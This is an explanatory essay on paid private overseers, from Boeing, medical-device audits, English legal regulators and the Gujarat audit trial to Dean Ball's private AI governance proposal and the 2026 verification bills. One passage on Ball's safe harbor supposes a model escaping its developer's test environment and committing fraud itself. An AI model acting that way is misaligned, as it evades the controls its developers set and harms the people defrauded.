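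The US government tightened the rules on delegation instead of ending it. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people who do its work inside manufacturers, and prohibits managers from interfering with them. The FAA also took back the final approval of each new 737 MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and federal accident investigators later faulted both Boeing's control of its factory and the FAA's oversight. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume the final approval of some aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA.

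### One audit for several countries

Companies that sell medical devices in several countries have traditionally faced separate inspections for each. A group of regulators began trying to agree on a common set of rules in 1992, but disbanded in 2011 without success. The more modest Medical Device Single Audit Program lets a manufacturer hire one private auditing organization to check its quality management against the rules of each participating country where it sells. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States then accept the report. They also audit the auditors, partly by watching them at work. By August 2018, 14 auditing organizations had full or provisional recognition.

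Clark and Hadfield note that governments set these rules in some detail, so the program is only partly a regulatory market. They still see advantages over the two failures. The auditors are independent companies, a formal system oversees them, and an auditor that captured one government would still have to satisfy the others. That last point is plausible, but shared oversight can also tempt each government to leave the work to the rest, a free-riding risk that Clark and Hadfield raise when they discuss global regulatory markets in general.

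They also point to growth from 222 participating manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the surge came as a Canadian mandate approached. Manufacturers were slow to join when the program was voluntary. Medtech Insight's *FDA Report* put the total at 45 halfway through a three-year pilot that aimed for 330. Canada then announced that from 2019 it would require the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices.

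Later counts are of factories, so they are not directly comparable with the number of manufacturers. Mark Abdoo, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, gave totals of 229 in early 2017 and 6,459 by the third quarter of 2022. In *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil*, Levy, Pilgrim and Loh (2026) report 7,357 in June 2025, 4.2% more than a year earlier. Canada is still the only country that makes the audit compulsory. According to Emergo by UL (2025), the audit must cover every member country where the manufacturer sells, so a manufacturer cannot limit it to the country with the easiest rules.

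None of these numbers measures how well the audits find faults. Measuring that would require re-inspections like the ones Medicare does at accredited hospitals. A European scandal gives reason for caution. For years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone, while the German certifier it paid, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The certifier announced its visits in advance, and employees hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and the EU later required unannounced audits.

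### Lawyers in England and Wales

Clark and Hadfield write that the Legal Services Act 2007 has all the features of a regulatory market. The Act created a public body, the Legal Services Board, which approves and oversees the organizations that regulate lawyers. Anyone who wants to do certain kinds of legal work, such as representing clients in the higher courts, must get a license from an approved regulator, follow its rules and pay its fees. By 2019 there were nine approved regulators. Most came from the old professional bodies, which had to separate regulation from lobbying for lawyers. The Law Society, for example, set up the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA).

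Competition between these regulators stayed weak because each was tied to a professional title. A solicitor who wanted a different regulator would usually have to qualify for a different profession, which could take years. Law firms can switch more easily, but they entered the system only in 2012, and most had little choice of regulator until after 2017. New kinds of legal business won about a third of the market within three to six years and had more satisfied customers. But the regulators mostly kept their old methods, so the benefits seem to have come from competition between legal service providers, not between regulators.

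Clark and Hadfield think the designers could have fixed this fairly easily if they had set out to create a market for regulation. That may be too optimistic, because clients can tell from a lawyer's professional title what training the lawyer has had, and it would be hard to let lawyers change regulators freely without making the title less informative.

The SRA's biggest recent failure involved Axiom Ince, a law firm that had grown quickly by buying others. The SRA closed it in October 2023, after about £60 million of clients' money went missing. The Legal Services Board commissioned an independent review, which concluded in October 2024 that the SRA had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently. The board then began enforcement action to give the SRA binding directions on how to improve.

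The Act lets the board seek to cancel a regulator's approval, but the SRA regulates the great majority of law firms and no other regulator could easily take them on. The board therefore has much the same problem with the SRA as the SEC has with S&P. The problem is less severe for the board because it can direct the SRA to make changes without closing it down.

### The Gujarat experiment

These cases cannot show how the same overseers would have behaved under different incentives. A randomized trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, comes much closer to showing this. Farmers there took the state government to court in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie (2019), a group that funds development research. In response, the High Court required polluting factories to commission environmental audits. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who visited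 three times a year and sent their reports to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

As safeguards, the court required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the low price of audits suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the main type in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees.

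The researchers and the board studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010, and randomly chose about half for a new system. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
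- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some plants that had stayed in the old system. There, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The pattern is clearest for particles in the smoke from boilers:

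| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new system | 39% | 14% |

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution under the new one, so the change was not simply due to better auditors choosing to join it.

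The plants also polluted less, with average pollution falling by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL, the researchers' network, describes this as a cut in both air and water pollution, but the reduction in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

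Most of the improvement under more honest audits came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board was most likely to punish them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Under the new system, reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomize its timing, and something else could have changed. They argue, sensibly, that the parts reinforce one another. If auditors were not randomly assigned to firms, they could still win clients by being lenient, which would weaken the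 effect of backchecks. They could also keep the higher fee and continue to invent readings if there were no backchecks. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price for the audit. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also call for random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system will also need pooled fees, so that firms do not pay their auditors directly.

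### What makes a paid overseer reliable?

Who pays the overseer probably matters less than the control that comes with paying. Plants in Gujarat still bear the cost of their audits, but they cannot choose a lenient auditor, bargain down the fee or dismiss an auditor who reports bad news. This is a problem for regulatory markets, in which firms must be free to choose and switch regulators. Clark and Hadfield blame a lack of switching for disappointing results in English legal services, yet in Gujarat the freedom to shop for an auditor was part of the problem. A regulatory market could keep that freedom only if the government caught lenient regulators before they won many clients by being lenient. The trial does not show whether backchecks could do that without random assignment.

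In 2010 the US Senate voted for something similar to random assignment for credit ratings. A board would assign agencies to new asset-backed securities, so issuers could no longer pick their own. The final Dodd-Frank Act only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it.

Someone else has to repeat part of the overseer's work, whoever chooses the overseer. The backchecks in Gujarat covered only a fifth of readings, but auditors could not predict which ones, and in the second year their pay depended on the results. The SEC could not recheck credit ratings in this way because Congress had barred it from regulating the rating agencies' methods. Repeat checks cost money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, including the cost of cutting pollution, and brought benefits of about $7,300.

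The government also needs a penalty that it can realistically use. Revoking a license is a weak threat when one overseer has half the market. Clark and Hadfield suggest a cap on market share to protect competition, and a cap would also make the threat more credible. Licenses for narrow kinds of work would help too, because a government could suspend part of an overseer's business, as the SEC did with S&P. Exposure to lawsuits is another possible penalty. Some proposals go further and would replace verifiers with insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk.

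Legal powers, however, are of little use without people to exercise them. The FAA had the authority to check the work of Boeing's unit throughout the development of the 737 MAX, but it had too few inspectors, and its managers sometimes overruled them.

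## How was the model adapted to frontier AI developers?

Ball's April 2025 framework keeps Hadfield and Clark's competing, government-licensed private regulators, but lets frontier developers choose whether to hire one rather than compelling them to. Those that do would receive a safe harbor, a legal protection that lasts as long as they meet its conditions.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
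| Must firms join? | Yes | No, and they can leave |
| Why do they comply? | The law requires it, and regulators can fine them | Certification protects them from some lawsuits |
| Who decides how safe is safe enough? | Government, by setting outcomes | Private bodies, though lawmakers could add targets later |
| What does government do? | Sets outcomes, licenses regulators, tracks results and oversees the market | Licenses, audits and investigates private bodies, without broad power to make rules |
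| What does the scheme cover? | Potentially any AI, including questions of fairness | Mainly physical injury and loss of property from frontier AI software |
| What happens to a lax regulator? | Government restricts, suspends or revokes its license | Government revokes its license, and all its clients lose their protection |

A commission would license the verifiers. In a federal version, its members would include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and people from outside government appointed by Congress and the president. Ball wants the commission to judge applicants on little besides their technical ability and independence, because he fears that wider powers would invite political interference.

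Each licensed verifier would publish its own standards for safety and security and audit its clients once a year. It would oversee each client's whole company, including models used only internally, because developers change their models too often for a single model to be a useful unit of regulation. Ball leaves the methods open because he expects AI to do much of the work, for example by writing tests or monitoring other systems.

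The safe harbor covers only tort claims, in which people seek compensation for wrongful harm, and only when a user's misuse of the model caused the harm. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud a thousand people, the victims could not sue the developer. They could still sue if the model escaped from the developer's test environment and committed the fraud itself. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply, and a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection. Ball had initially proposed a shield against all tort claims in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The paper also offers weaker versions, such as limiting full protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage.

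### Why protection from lawsuits?

Tort law already governs AI development in the United States by default, and Ball thinks it is poorly suited to the job. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards, in whatever order the cases arrived. Victims would tend to sue the richest company involved, whether or not it was the most responsible. He notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. In the earlier post, he also says that the threat of lawsuits can lead a developer to keep quiet about an unlikely danger so that it can later argue nobody could have foreseen it.

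Ball also compares AI with older infrastructure such as telephones and electricity. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone, and nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes committed with electricity. This comparison is the most disputable part of his case, because a developer can train a model to refuse many harmful requests, while a power company cannot supply electricity that won't run a counterfeiter's printing press. Ball accepts much of this objection. He argues that if AI agents could commit 10,000 frauds in a day, having the developer prevent them would be more efficient than leaving the police to pursue each one. He wants an expert verifier, rather than a jury, to judge the developer's precautions.

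Ball's reliance on these comparisons is a little surprising, because he warns in his earlier post that analogies with cars, airplanes or nuclear weapons "constrain our imaginations". He argues that AI will make possible kinds of oversight that no earlier regulator could have used. His framework mentions private bodies including the American Law Institute, which drafts influential summaries of tort law, and the Frontier Model Forum, through which AI companies share safety information. It does not mention FINRA or Underwriters Laboratories.

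*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that Ball also likens the arrangement to bank supervision. The closest his 2025 framework comes to this comparison is one sentence predicting that governing frontier firms will require a "macroprudential" posture. Financial regulators use that word for protecting the financial system as a whole, as opposed to checking that each bank is sound. Ball's point is that a few AI companies may come to supply infrastructure that much of the economy relies on. He does not borrow anything specific from bank supervision.

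Ball's commission would audit verifiers periodically, but he does not propose routinely retesting the models they have passed. This is a weakness, because in the precedents similar retesting revealed how much hospital inspectors had missed and was part of the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

### Hayek, public choice and the monopoly regulator

Ball draws more on political economy than on the history of regulation. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between systems built around a process and systems built around a goal. He compares his task to designing a constitution, which sets out how people will settle disputes but not what they should aim for. This explains his largest departure from Hadfield and Clark, which is that he starts with a procedure rather than a goal chosen by government. Once there is enough data on actual harms, he suggests, lawmakers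 could set targets such as a maximum number of injuries involving models built by a verifier's clients.

Ball bases his case against a single government agency on public choice theory, which treats officials and politicians as people with interests of their own. Its best-known warning is that industries capture their regulators, but Ball worries at least as much about lobbying by groups outside the AI industry. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all lose work to AI, and a central agency would give them one place to lobby for rules that protect their jobs, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's output. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

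He also objects to the government's monopoly on regulation, arguing that Americans value competition in most things yet assume that only the government can regulate. In his scheme, verifiers would compete with one another, and the whole market would compete with the tort system, since a developer could leave and face lawsuits instead. But the verifiers' customers are the developers, who have reason to prefer a lenient verifier.

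### One lax verifier, two developers

Ball's main answer to this race to the bottom is to make all of a regulator's clients lose their protection if it loses its license. Suppose Companies A and B both choose Private Regulator C because it is the most lenient. One of B's models then causes major harm, and the commission finds that C oversaw B poorly and revokes C's license. Company A loses its protection too, although its models have harmed nobody. If A and B can foresee this, both have a reason to avoid C from the start.

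In the earlier post's fuller version of the story, a verifier secretly agrees to overlook a security flaw in one client's model because the fix would use too much computing power. An attacker exploits the flaw and steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. After the verifier loses its license, its innocent client can move to another verifier, but the guilty client may struggle to find one that will accept it.

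The penalty gives developers a reason to care whether their verifier is competent, which bond issuers lacked when they shopped for credit ratings. But it is probably weaker than Ball suggests. A lenient verifier saves its clients money every year, while the penalty applies only if something goes badly wrong and the government then investigates and proves negligence. A developer also cannot easily detect a secret deal between its verifier and a rival. An innocent client has little to fear if it can quickly move to another verifier. If no other verifier has room for it, revoking the license would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate, for the same reason that the SEC cannot easily ban a large rating agency.

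Ball also does not say whether revocation would apply to the harm that led to it. If it applied only to later harms, the people B's model had injured would still have no claim against B unless they could prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

### Does the change reopen the democratic deficit?

Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make the value choices. Ball's scheme leaves many of those choices to private bodies, at least until lawmakers set targets, because each verifier decides how much care is enough and the commission mainly checks whether the verifier is competent. Ball reduces this problem by excluding discrimination and other contested subjects, but disputes about acceptable risk remain.

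The existing alternative to Ball's scheme is a jury that decides after the harm has happened. Juries are not elected either, but they hear from the victim. Under Ball's scheme, the developer chooses a verifier whose standard it finds acceptable, and an injured third party who had no part in that choice loses the right to sue. Even rough government targets from the outset would answer much of this objection.

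Making the scheme optional probably reduces the legal risk from constitutional limits on delegating power to private bodies, because a developer that can opt out is under much less compulsion than a stockbroker regulated by FINRA.

It does not address the shortage of customers that Hadfield and Clark concede. Ball expects verifiers to find niches, such as start-ups that build AI agents, models that anyone can download, or robotics. That would produce more verifiers but not necessarily more competition, since a robotics specialist could not replace a verifier that can examine the most capable language models. He also expects philanthropists to fund some verifiers, which would make them less dependent on a handful of clients. Independence is also hard to secure because many of the experts work for the developers. Ball suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting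 the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

### What if a developer opts out?

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, the policy writer Anton Leicht supports a market-led approach but sees a gap in this one. A developer that believed it was about to release a world-changing system might not care about future lawsuits, and could leave the scheme just when oversight mattered most. Government would therefore need to be able to step in. But if private verifiers were handling the everyday problems, politicians would have less reason to fund that ability, and it could weaken.

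Ball's framework partly answers Leicht's objection. It lists government access to models before release, to test for national security risks, among the safeguards that a governance system should encourage. But the objection still seems right, because an optional scheme cannot compel a developer to give that access, and a safe harbor works best on companies that expect to be operating and facing lawsuits for years to come.

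Leicht also expects national security to disrupt the market. Governments might exempt the most sensitive models from private checks, or require verifiers to meet expensive security standards that would keep new competitors out. His last objection is that Ball's plan relies on the threat of lawsuits to persuade developers to join. Fixing the tort system would remove that incentive, he argues, so politicians would leave it unfixed for every other new technology. Ball replied in a comment that he "rejects the casino" of random liability. Leicht answers that the plan preserves random liability and uses it to scare developers into joining.

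Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, questioned Ball in comments on a copy of the earlier post. He published the exchange as *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, without a conclusion. He found much of the plan appealing, and after reading Ball's replies he was no longer sure he agreed with all of his own comments.

### Would insurers do better?

LawAI's essay objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, the same arrangement that encouraged false reports in Gujarat. The essay proposes that governments make developers buy liability insurance instead. Developers would still pay the insurers, but an insurer that underestimated a danger would lose its own money.

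That is a better incentive than any fee, and fire insurers once funded Underwriters Laboratories for much the same reason. But insurers do not yet know enough to act on it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers need trusted outside evaluations before they can cover catastrophic AI risks. If so, mandatory insurance would create demand for verifiers but could not replace them.

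Insurance also has limits. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer, so it stands to lose less than the harm it is supposed to prevent. Another LawAI post, by an employee of an AI insurance start-up, leaves open the possibility that insurers might spend their effort on avoiding payouts. A law could require both insurance and verification, but Ball's full safe harbor would remove many of the liability claims that give insurers a reason to be careful.

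### What reached law

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned similar ideas into model legislation, which lawmakers introduced in several states. Ball says he did not help draft any bill. The versions that have advanced furthest differ a good deal from his plan.

| | Fathom's model | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot | Federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Basis for state bills | Signed in September 2026 | Enacted in spring 2026 | Pending in the House |
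| Is joining voluntary? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, for the largest developers |
| Who licenses? | Originally the state attorney general | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection | An under secretary of commerce |
| Who pays? | Typically the developer | The company under assessment may pay | Typically the company | The developer hires the verifier |
| What legal protection follows? | At first a defense against tort claims, later a presumption of care | None, though an audit can be evidence | A presumption that helps in court but is not full immunity | None for developers, near-immunity for verifiers |

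Fathom originally proposed giving certified developers an affirmative defense, which can defeat a claim even when the facts alleged are true. It later proposed a rebuttable presumption that a certified company had met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A court would assume the company had met that standard unless the victim proved otherwise. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also has government set outcome-based standards, which brings the model back toward Hadfield and Clark's.

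The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyzed a version of California's bill that gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by certified models. The successive bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators reduced this immunity to a rebuttable presumption and then removed the presumption. They also moved licensing from the attorney general to a new commission, which they later dropped.

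SB 813 was enacted without the liability shield. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer can show a court that it passed an audit, but it probably could have done so without the law. LawAI's essay describes the shield, but its report that the bill failed is out of date. The law lets companies pay the verifiers that assess them, at market rates, if the amount does not depend on the result. The agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria for choosing verifiers.

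SB 813 creates an official list of verifiers but gives developers little reason to hire one. Demand may have to come from customers or from other laws. For example, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Illinois now requires major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. OpenAI supported SB 813 and a companion law that sets up a registry of AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both because it feared a separate California regime, according to *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026).

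Connecticut kept some legal protection but gave verifiers a more modest task than judging whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and the pilot will test whether they can ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make verification compulsory for some frontier developers. It would apply to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI-related spending over three years. *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) would require a verifier to report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the secretary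 of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. The private verifier would investigate but leave the decision to the government, which is the safer arrangement after FINRA's trouble in court.

The bill also lets the under secretary order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings. These could work like Gujarat's backchecks if officials ordered them often and without warning, but the bill doesn't require this. A verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

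The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a model is "safe enough" only once its developer has reduced catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Under this unusual definition, Congress would formally set the outcome, as Hadfield and Clark recommend, but a verifier might have to weigh future medical discoveries against a small chance of mass death, which is largely a value judgment. The under secretary would have to approve each verifier's methods, so government would take back some of that judgment, along with much of the technical work.

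Ball would protect developers from lawsuits, while the bill would protect verifiers. People injured in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct. This may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it leaves the loss of a license as the main penalty for careless work. The threat of losing a license is credible only if clients have other verifiers to turn to. The bill would require the GAO to report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry.
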